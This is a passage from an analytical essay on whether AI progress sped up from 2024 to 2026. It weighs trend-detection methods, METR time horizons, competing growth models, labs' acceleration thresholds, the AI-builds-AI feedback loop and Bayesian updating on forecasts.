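The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations where the pace never changed, it found a speed-up 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if it never missed a real speed-up, an average alarm would have a Bayes factor of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who gave a speed-up a 10% chance beforehand should therefore raise that to at most 23% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

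On the real data, the method found the 1.95-fold increase of April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold. In practice, people took much longer than three months to recognise the change. In 2025, METR reported a possible speed-up, and Ho and colleagues published their finding late that year. A forecast made in September 2024 by extending the old trend would have been only slightly too low over the following year.

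A more ambitious test looks for capability growth whose acceleration is itself increasing. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) calls this a "jolt" and defines it as a positive third derivative of capability. But ordinary exponential growth passes this test too, even though its doubling time never changes. If capability is e^(*kt*), its third derivative is *k*³e^(*kt*), which is positive whenever *k* is. Orban accepts that a positive third derivative isn't enough to show that doubling times are shrinking.

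His detector found 92% of the jolts in simulated data with medium noise and raised false alarms 8% of the time. These rates are much better than those of Ho and colleagues, but they depend on how he designed the simulations, and he didn't apply the detector to any real series. Each further derivative magnifies the errors in the data, so such a detector would have great difficulty finding a jolt in data from only a dozen or so record-setting models.

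### Steady growth, an explosion or a temporary boost

Even if progress did speed up in 2024, the curve may keep growing exponentially at the new rate, its doubling times may keep shrinking, or the boost may fade. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results with several such curves, which match the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

The case for shrinking doubling times rests more on theory than on the data. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) calls it a good argument that AGI would be able to do tasks of any length. Its horizon would then be infinite, which can't happen in a finite time if every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 890 days. If each takes 5% less, it takes 1,780 days. METR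 says that such forecasts depend heavily on the exact rate and that there is little data to estimate it.

Jacob Hilton, a former mathematician who works at the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2025 that such curves deserve little weight when we extend METR's measurements. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, he suggests a limit of about 5%. He expects progress to speed up eventually, if AI begins to do much of the research on AI, but he doesn't think we can tell when from the measurements so far.

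His main argument is that the cheap early growth of reinforcement learning, which Ord also described, explains the recent trend. Once that growth ends, progress should return towards the older trend. Another new method might then bring another boost, but we can't use the size of one boost to estimate how often boosts happen. The longer trend is better evidence of their frequency because it may already include several.

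Hilton also doubts that an AI could learn a general skill for handling projects of any length. A project of ten million working years may be harder than ten separate projects of one million years, because someone has to combine the results. He adds that a model training on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often, so it should need about twice as much computing to learn. Exponential growth in computing should therefore produce exponential growth in horizons.

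One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of explosive progress, replied that he mostly agreed about the data. He still favoured the view that doubling times shrink, because he found it hard to believe that going from million-year tasks to ten-million-year tasks takes as much extra ability as going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks. Hilton responds to the argument about infinite horizons that any complex system makes some errors, so an AI that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete fewer than 99% of ten-million-year tasks.

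Hilton proposed forecasting by extending an exponential trend, using data from a period as long as the forecast, such as one year of data to forecast one year ahead and five years of data to forecast five years ahead. The index rose in a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026, so the evidence so far supports him over those who expected an ever-steeper curve. But the index also hasn't returned to the slower trend he expected.

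In 2026 Hilton began to wonder whether mathematics was an exception. He quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who had seen models solve problems each year that take people about ten times as long as the year before, going from five seconds to one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes, which is a doubling every 110 days. On this trend, Brown expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, in 2028 at the earliest. He says it happened much sooner. Hilton would count a confirmed break in this trend as substantial evidence against his argument. But he warns that announcements of solved problems favour problems that happen to suit AI, and notes that Epoch AI's index of mathematics scores hadn't started rising faster over the same period.

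The opposite view is that the boost will soon fade. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suggest that the apparent exponential consists of separate technologies that each grow quickly and then level off. In their model, a time horizon is

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*),

where *b* is the ability of the basic model, *r* is the added ability from reasoning training, and the two *γ*s are constants. Both *b* and *r* follow S-shaped curves. Because the model multiplies them, a new technology can keep the total growing exponentially just as an older one levels off. Without further breakthroughs, growth stops.

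The model, fitted to METR's data up to November 2025, puts the midpoint of the basic curve in November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also tried a single S-shaped curve, with a midpoint in June 2025. It had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They admit the comparison isn't fair, because METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Their score uses errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts 32,400 times as much as on a one-minute horizon, and the result depends almost entirely on the last few models.

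Later results contradict the single S-shaped curve. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the midpoint, has a horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's January table, so the curve should level off at no more than about seven hours. Three months after the data ended, Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly 12 hours, and it still reached seven with the public tasks excluded.

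The version with two curves is harder to dismiss. An S-shaped curve grows at half its original percentage rate by its midpoint, so the gains from reasoning should have been slowing noticeably by the midpoint in June 2026. METR's tasks can no longer measure such a slowdown, and the index showed none by September. That counts against the model, though three months after the midpoint is too soon to rule out a slowdown. Ge and colleagues consider continued exponential growth plausible and present their model as an alternative rather than a firm forecast.

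### Ways to mistake something else for a speed-up

The simplest mistake is to choose the starting date after seeing the data. Someone who notices a run of good results in 2024 and starts the line there will find fast progress even if the run was partly luck. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. If the first model's true horizon were twice its measured value and the last model's were half, there would be only 6.2 doublings, or one every 118 days. Fitting a line through all the models reduces this error, and testing the trend on later data guards against it better. The speed-up in both main series passed such a test.

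Benchmarks can also change along with the methods they measure, because researchers tend to write new tests for things models have just begun to do, and companies then train models for those tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks would feed into the index. Ho and colleagues found that the overall trend changed little when they varied the selection of benchmarks, but they did this before the 2026 additions. METR avoids the problem of new tests by giving every model the same tasks, though most of those tasks still suit reinforcement learning.

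A saturated test usually hides a speed-up, because a model that already scores 98% has little room to improve. The index largely avoids this problem as long as some of its benchmarks remain hard. But if nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the method can't measure how difficult that benchmark is. Ho and colleagues suspect that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, so a model that later does well on one of them may get too high a score.

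Reasoning models also use more computing for each answer. A company can raise a model's score by letting it think ten times as long, without training a better model. Users who pay for the extra computing get a real gain, but the scores then mix changes in ability with changes in spending. Neither main series holds computing per answer fixed, so a one-time increase in thinking time temporarily looks like faster progress.

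| Possible cause of a false speed-up | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizons | WeirdML index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date chosen afterwards | Mostly avoided by testing on later data | Mostly avoided by testing on later data | No speed-up found |
| New tests that suit new methods | Exposed | Avoids new tests, but its tasks suit the new methods | Mostly avoided |
| Saturated tests | Mostly avoided | Exposed above 16 hours | Partly corrected |
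| More computing per answer | Exposed | Exposed | Partly limited by five attempts and no tools |

Frequent releases can have a similar effect, because each one is another chance to set a record. Epoch AI checked for this by connecting the releases with sloping lines and fitting the curves to the daily values along them. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

Of these causes, only computing per answer easily explains why several measures sped up at about the same time, because it rose for all of them when reasoning models arrived. There is therefore good evidence that the best models began to improve faster, but it is less clear how much faster they improved for a fixed amount of computing per answer.

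### Thresholds for a dangerous speed-up

AI companies have begun to define how much progress must speed up before they take extra precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three such definitions. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes largely from automated research. OpenAI's is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and includes no number.

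The first two definitions both imply one extra year of progress. Twice the normal pace for a year produces two years of progress in one, and five times the normal pace for three months produces 15 months of progress in three. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal pace for at least three months. They would measure the pace with a capabilities index, using a fixed past period as the baseline. If the baseline period moved forward over time, a gradual speed-up would raise the baseline too, and the ratio might never reach five.

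They tried this on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model scored about 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 between two earlier Claude models. A rate of five times the baseline would have required a score of about 175.

This calculation uses only two models for each rate, so small errors matter a great deal. If the gain of 16 points were wrong by 4 points in either direction, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.3. The model would still be below the proposed threshold, but it could fall on either side of a threshold set at two or three times the normal pace.

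More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment published on 5 November 2026 that progress at the company had about doubled. This estimate was higher than Anthropic's, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR said that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. A doubling would match the size of the change in Anthropic's threshold, but it wouldn't show whether AI was the cause. Outsiders can't yet check the estimate against the public indices, because those include a model only once someone outside the company can test it.

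## Does AI that helps to build AI set this period apart?

The recent doubling in Anthropic's pace matters more if AI caused it, because AI could then cause the next one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI probably caused most of it. Earlier booms had little of this feedback loop, in which better AI makes researchers more productive at building AI. The expert system that configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation couldn't help anyone write a better expert system. Today's models write software, which is a large part of AI research.

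I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says that no such system exists yet. But this feedback loop can start long before then, since an AI that makes human researchers 20% faster already speeds up work on the next AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good's conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because even fully automated research can slow down if new ideas become hard enough to find.

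### When the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much computing to reach the same ability. In their basic model, progress speeds up by itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms increase each year's further improvements, not counting help from AI. The same 1% also makes AI *c*% more capable, and each 1% of capability increases the year's improvements by *b*%. The threshold is 1 because anything that is 1% larger needs 1% larger additions to keep growing at the same rate. In industries from farming to computer chips, *a* is well below 1, so AI's help, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference to reach the threshold.

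Suppose that *a* is 0.2, *c* is 1, and efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time (all invented figures). If *b* is 0.6, the total is 0.8, and the next two doublings take 13.8 and 15.8 months. If *b* is 1, the total is 1.2, and those doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into less than eight years, so this model, like Roodman's curve, must fail at some point.

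### Work that AI can't speed up

The loop weakens if people still have to do part of the research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI can do 80% of a laboratory's work. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the laboratory works 3.6 times as fast. Speeding up AI's share another tenfold raises this only to 4.8 times, and no further speedup can raise it above 5. So *b* falls as AI improves, unless AI also takes over some of the remaining 20%.

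Anthropic has already run into this problem. Claude wrote so much code that human reviewers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that research sped up much less. A commenter on his post noted that if half the work wasn't coding, and coding couldn't go ahead without it, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that either the other work limits coding less strictly than this or much of the extra code isn't very useful.

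AI may also be taking over some of the work that people do to build AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for Claude models from 2025.

Computing is the other scarce input. About 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A thousand additional AI researchers could propose more experiments, but they would have to share the same chips, and they would also need chips to run. Nobody knows how far better thinking can replace experiments. One attempt to estimate this from the relative prices of researchers and computing was inconclusive. Better AI also brings in money that companies can spend on more chips, but this second feedback loop is slower.

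Even a loop that passes the threshold may speed up progress only temporarily. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. The loop also needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research, so it could make the speed claim true without making the arrival claim true.

### A rough estimate of the loop's strength

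To estimate how strong the loop is, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as

*r* × *e* × *s* > 1.

The return to research, *r*, is the long-run percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They set it at 1 because both efficiency and effort had roughly tripled each year. The second factor, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, *s*, measures how much the index rises as algorithms become more efficient. They set it at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. With these values, the product exceeds 1 only if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

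Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think "fourfold" is probably an exaggeration, so the true figure may be lower. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

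A loop with a strength of 0.6 is below the threshold but can still make progress much faster. If additional researchers improve algorithms by 1%, the resulting AI adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%.

The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, *r* would be 2.1 and the product would be about 1.2, above the threshold. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold, the product would be only 0.2. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, *e* would be about 18%, enough to pass the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower *r*. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing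 used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### What the laboratories measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. The index uses internal messages and documents to rate the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

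Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also doesn't show how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes additional measures, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to capital. If AI were replacing researchers, the budget should shift from salaries to computing.

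OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also in September, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. The definition describes what the system can do, so even if the claim is correct, we can't infer from it how much the system speeds up research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

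### How much of the doubling is due to AI?

During an 11-week investigation, METR got better evidence than outsiders usually do: test scores for unreleased models, data on computing, and interviews with about 15 members of staff. It found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though it considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it by about 80%.

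Anthropic's own estimates are lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives them as at least 1.5 times the earlier pace when Opus 5.5 came out in September, and about 1.7 times in a later report on Haiku 5.5. Neither figure establishes the doubling that would meet Anthropic's threshold for extra precautions, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has read the new assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

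Staff surveys give much larger numbers. In October, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the new model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5. But METR considers the answers very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

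METR's estimate has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index, like the public one, favours tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR's estimate also covers only one company, which could double its pace by catching up with rivals even if the best models in the industry improved no faster.

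In September, the technologist Ramez Naam had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's level had risen but its rate of improvement hadn't kept climbing. He wrote before METR published its results for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump. METR's results make a recent speed-up more likely, but they don't show that the pace will keep rising, because a loop below the threshold can also produce one doubling and then no more.

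### What the loop does to the yearly chance

If AI helps to build AI, the hazard rate depends on how capable AI already is. An average over the years since 1956 would then understate today's rate, because AI contributed almost nothing to AI research in most of those years.

Suppose that transformative AI had a 2% chance of arriving each year at the old pace of AI progress, and that this chance is proportional to the pace. If AI's help has doubled the pace, this year's chance is 4%. The table compares three possible futures, all with invented numbers.

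| What happens to the pace | Chance this year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at the old level | 2% | 18% |
| It doubles once | 4% | 34% |
| It doubles, then rises by a quarter each year | 4% | 77% |

The last two rows have the same chance for this year, but their ten-year chances differ by more than a factor of two. A self-sustaining loop would therefore raise the chance that the years ahead are special more than the chance that this year is.

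Davidson's takeoff model, published in 2023, includes this kind of loop and originally predicted that AI could automate the whole economy around 2040. A 2025 update raised the combined growth of computing and algorithmic efficiency from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year, which moved the date to late 2034. Assuming that the AI of 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks moved it to late 2028. That assumption is mostly a guess, and it accounts for about half of the change from 2040 to 2028. Allowing for slower growth in spending moved the date back to about 2030. In the central run, AI improves more in the two years around full automation than in the decade before.

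### How to tell that the threshold has been passed

The clearest sign would be progress that kept speeding up at a company whose staff and computing had stopped growing. Each gain of, say, ten points on a broad index would have to take less time than the one before. A single faster gain wouldn't be enough, because a one-off improvement could explain it.

Leading companies are unlikely to stop buying chips just to run this test. A company could instead randomly assign research teams an older or a newer model and compare how much they achieve with the same amount of computing. If the newer model raised research output by more than 15% for each point on the index, the loop would be strong enough by Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate. The company would still have to repeat the experiment with later models, because the loop could weaken again once AI had made the easiest improvements.

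## How far should recent rapid gains move a forecast?

Outsiders can't run such an experiment and have only published results, which have improved quickly since 2024. How far these results should move a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected, because progress she expected gives her no reason to shorten her timeline.

Suppose someone predicted in January that AGI would arrive in 2034, and that time horizons would double three times a year until then. If horizons double three times this year, she should still predict 2034. By December AGI is a year closer, but only because a year has passed. Four doublings would be a reason to predict an earlier date, and two a later one.

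The same result can therefore surprise one forecaster and not another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel of AI experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. An expert who had expected 3.4 hours by December should have concluded that progress was faster than she thought. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says he had predicted six hours, so the result gave him little reason to change his mind.

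### Counting the same gains twice

Someone who first asks in 2026 how likely AGI is will probably choose her prior after hearing about the progress of 2024 and 2025. If she then raises her estimate because that progress was fast, she has counted it twice. To avoid this, she could work out what she would have believed in early 2024 and treat everything since then as evidence, or she could keep today's estimate and update only on new results.

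Results that share a cause can also inflate an update. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity and progress in AI. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened in four tests of AI:

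| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI. Their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. But the superforecasters may have made only one mistake, underestimating language models. Anyone who has learned that from one test should find the other three results much less surprising, so the combined factor could be little higher than the factor for one test.

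### Is this a fast year?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how far a run of good years should move a forecast. Suppose that a tenth of years are fast for AI and the rest are ordinary, and that a fast year is followed by another fast year 80% of the time. Fast periods then last five years on average, and one begins about every 50 years. Suppose also that gains as large as those just observed are six times as likely in a fast year as in an ordinary one.

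The odds that this is a fast year are 1 to 9 before we account for the gains. Multiplying those odds by six gives 6 to 9, or a 40% chance.

The fast period, if there is one, may end before next year, or a new one may begin. Fast periods end in 2% of all years (20% of the fast tenth). They must begin equally often, which means after 1 in 45 ordinary years. The chance that next year is fast is therefore

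0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1/45 ≈ 33%.

These are odds of 1 to 2. If next year brings equally large gains, the odds become 6 to 2, or 75%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of years are fast, the same evidence gives much lower figures:

| | A tenth of years are fast | One year in 100 is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 10% | 1% |
| After one year of large gains | 40% | 6% |
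| At the start of the next year | 33% | 5% |
| After a second such year | 75% | 23% |
| After a third such year | 90% | 58% |

Two people can therefore agree about every measurement and still put the chance of a fast period at 75% and 23% after two years. By the third year their estimates are closer together, and both are above 50%.

The effect of a year without large gains depends on how likely such gains are in each kind of year. Suppose the chance is 60% in fast years and 10% in ordinary ones, which keeps the ratio at six. A first year without large gains would then lower the probability that the year is fast from 10% to just under 5%, while a year with them would raise it to 40%. Large gains appear in 15% of years, so the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%. This is another form of the rule about surprise, and it means that someone who is sure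 next year's results will make her more optimistic should be more optimistic already. The probability can also fall quickly, since one year without large gains after two with them would lower it from 75% to 41%.

The factor of six is the hardest number to defend, because defending it requires knowing how often an ordinary year would look this good. Ho and colleagues' test for speed-ups raised so many false alarms that one alarm had a Bayes factor of at most about 2.6. If the factor is 2.6 instead of six, two good years raise a 10% chance to only 39%.

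In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to its earlier pace, so he often put his forecasts about halfway between. This is sensible for someone who thinks the two are equally likely, but it means those forecasts will all be too low if the fast trend continues and all too high if it doesn't. The fast trend continued, so we should count the forecasts that were too low for this reason as evidence of one wrong guess rather than several.

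He also misjudged how steady progress would affect test scores. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them. A rise from 2% to 4% then represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects 10% to become 12% will be badly surprised even if progress hasn't sped up.

### A fast year need not be the decisive one

The 75% chance that this is a fast year is different from the chance that transformative AI arrives this year. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving in a fast year and a 0.5% chance in an ordinary one.

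| Chance that this is a fast year | Chance that transformative AI arrives this year |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75% |
| 40% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 3% |

Two years of large gains roughly triple the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, which matters a great deal for planning. But even someone who is certain that progress is fast that year should expect transformative AI not to arrive during it.

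In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania similarly distinguishes predicting that AI will improve very quickly from predicting that it will transform the world. He thinks those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been right, and that this makes the lack of economic disruption more puzzling. How puzzling it is again depends on what someone expected. Todd had written that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while, so the lack of disruption was no surprise to him. Someone who had expected mass unemployment by 2026 should move her forecast later.

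### When a conclusion is too startling to trust

MacAskill argues that some conclusions are so startling that reaching them should make us doubt our reasoning. He gives the example of a pack of cards dealt face up. If the dealer shuffled, every order had the same chance, about 1 in 10⁶⁸. A jumbled order gives nobody a reason to doubt the shuffle, but anyone who saw the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, would conclude that the dealer hadn't shuffled.

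Perfect order is different because it has another plausible explanation. Suppose one dealer in a thousand forgets to shuffle, and half of unshuffled packs are in perfect order. Forgetting then produces perfect order once in 2,000 deals, vastly more often than shuffling does. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is unlikely and a reasonably plausible alternative would explain why it seems true.

He thinks the claim that we live at the most influential time is fishy in this sense. If people often reason badly about the importance of their own time, then

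P(bad reasoning) × P(our time seems decisive | bad reasoning)

is much larger than the same product for good reasoning, since good reasoning would almost never lead to that conclusion. The impression that our time is decisive would then mostly be evidence of bad reasoning.

He gives two reasons to expect bad reasoning. One is that present events are more salient, because we see them in detail, while past ones have become familiar and future ones involve technologies nobody has imagined. His example is Li Si, an adviser who urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer the rival states without delay because it was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, so the moment was important, but its dynasty fell 15 years later, and many moments since have had as good a claim to that description.

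The other is confirmation bias. People who want the world to take extinction more seriously would be glad if others thought the risk was high, so they may look for arguments that it is high instead of weighing both sides. MacAskill includes himself in this group.

People also often make predictions to attract attention or build a reputation, as Harford (2026) notes in *The problem with P(doom)*. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success with his method but did well by advertising the forecasts that came true. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that we should be as wary of AI company heads who say AGI is near as we are of tobacco executives who say tobacco is safe.

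The record of public figures partly supports this suspicion. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than most. Todd finds that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Both findings can be right, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss.

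### A ceiling on the evidence

MacAskill's argument implies a limit on how far any evidence can raise the probability of a claim. The chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true can't exceed 1. If faulty reasoning or measurement would produce the same evidence 5% of the time when the claim is false, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. A prior of 1 in 1,000 then rises to 2% at most. Raising the same prior to 10% would require the chance of such an error to be below 0.9%.

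The ceiling is much less restrictive for ordinary claims, since a factor of 20 raises a prior of 10% to 69%. The possibility of error is therefore a weak reason to stay sceptical that AI is having a few fast years, though it is a strong reason to stay sceptical that this is the most important decade in history.

More evidence helps only if it can't fail in the same way as the evidence we already have. Suppose two sources each have a 5% chance of misleading us. If their errors are independent, together they can multiply the odds by at most 20 × 20 = 400, so a prior of 1 in 1,000 can rise to 29%. If the same flaw would make both misleading, the limit stays at 20. Ten programming tests that all favour tasks with checkable answers may therefore be little better evidence than one.

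Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI measurements have a flaw of this kind. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out many of the complications of real work. According to Naam, data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in practice than forecasts based on METR's chart suggest. He adds that the length of tasks AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

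His evidence is stronger on the level of ability than on its growth. Four months is a short period, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found that the pace had doubled. But if there is a 20% chance that test scores would rise this fast without a matching rise in useful ability, the scores can raise the odds of a claim about useful ability by at most a factor of five.

### Disbelief can be a bias too

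The same suspicion applies to people who expect little to change, because they also find the present more vivid than the future. They may picture the AI of 2035 as a slightly better version of today's. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an Epoch AI essay (Erdil, 2025), argues that this habit has repeatedly misled forecasters.

In 2013, economists estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that programmers would have to write explicit rules for every task. Deep learning soon made that assumption obsolete. A later book described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which fit the systems of the 2010s well but not the ones that write text and draw pictures. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could do. It left out programming, mathematics, image generation and question answering, which seemed to be the most important abilities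 by 2025.

Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumed that language models could affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of that work would be profitable, and that costs on those tasks would fall by about 15%. Multiplying these percentages gives roughly 0.7%. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but it leaves out every task that AI can't yet do, and he expects most of the economic gains to come from those tasks.

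Erdil thinks extrapolation often works better than theory for predicting progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, past scores are near zero and contain almost no information, so he starts from the human brain. Computers can already match estimates of the brain's computing power, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit set by physics, and people have so far used perhaps 10³⁰ on AI, which leaves 15 tenfold steps. If each step is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, and computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, or three of those steps, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the figure should be significantly higher because people can trade one use of computing for another.

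The calculation depends on its upper limit, which may be far above what people need, and on the assumption that every tenfold step has an equal chance. But it uses no test scores, so someone can take it as a prior and then update on recent gains without counting them twice.

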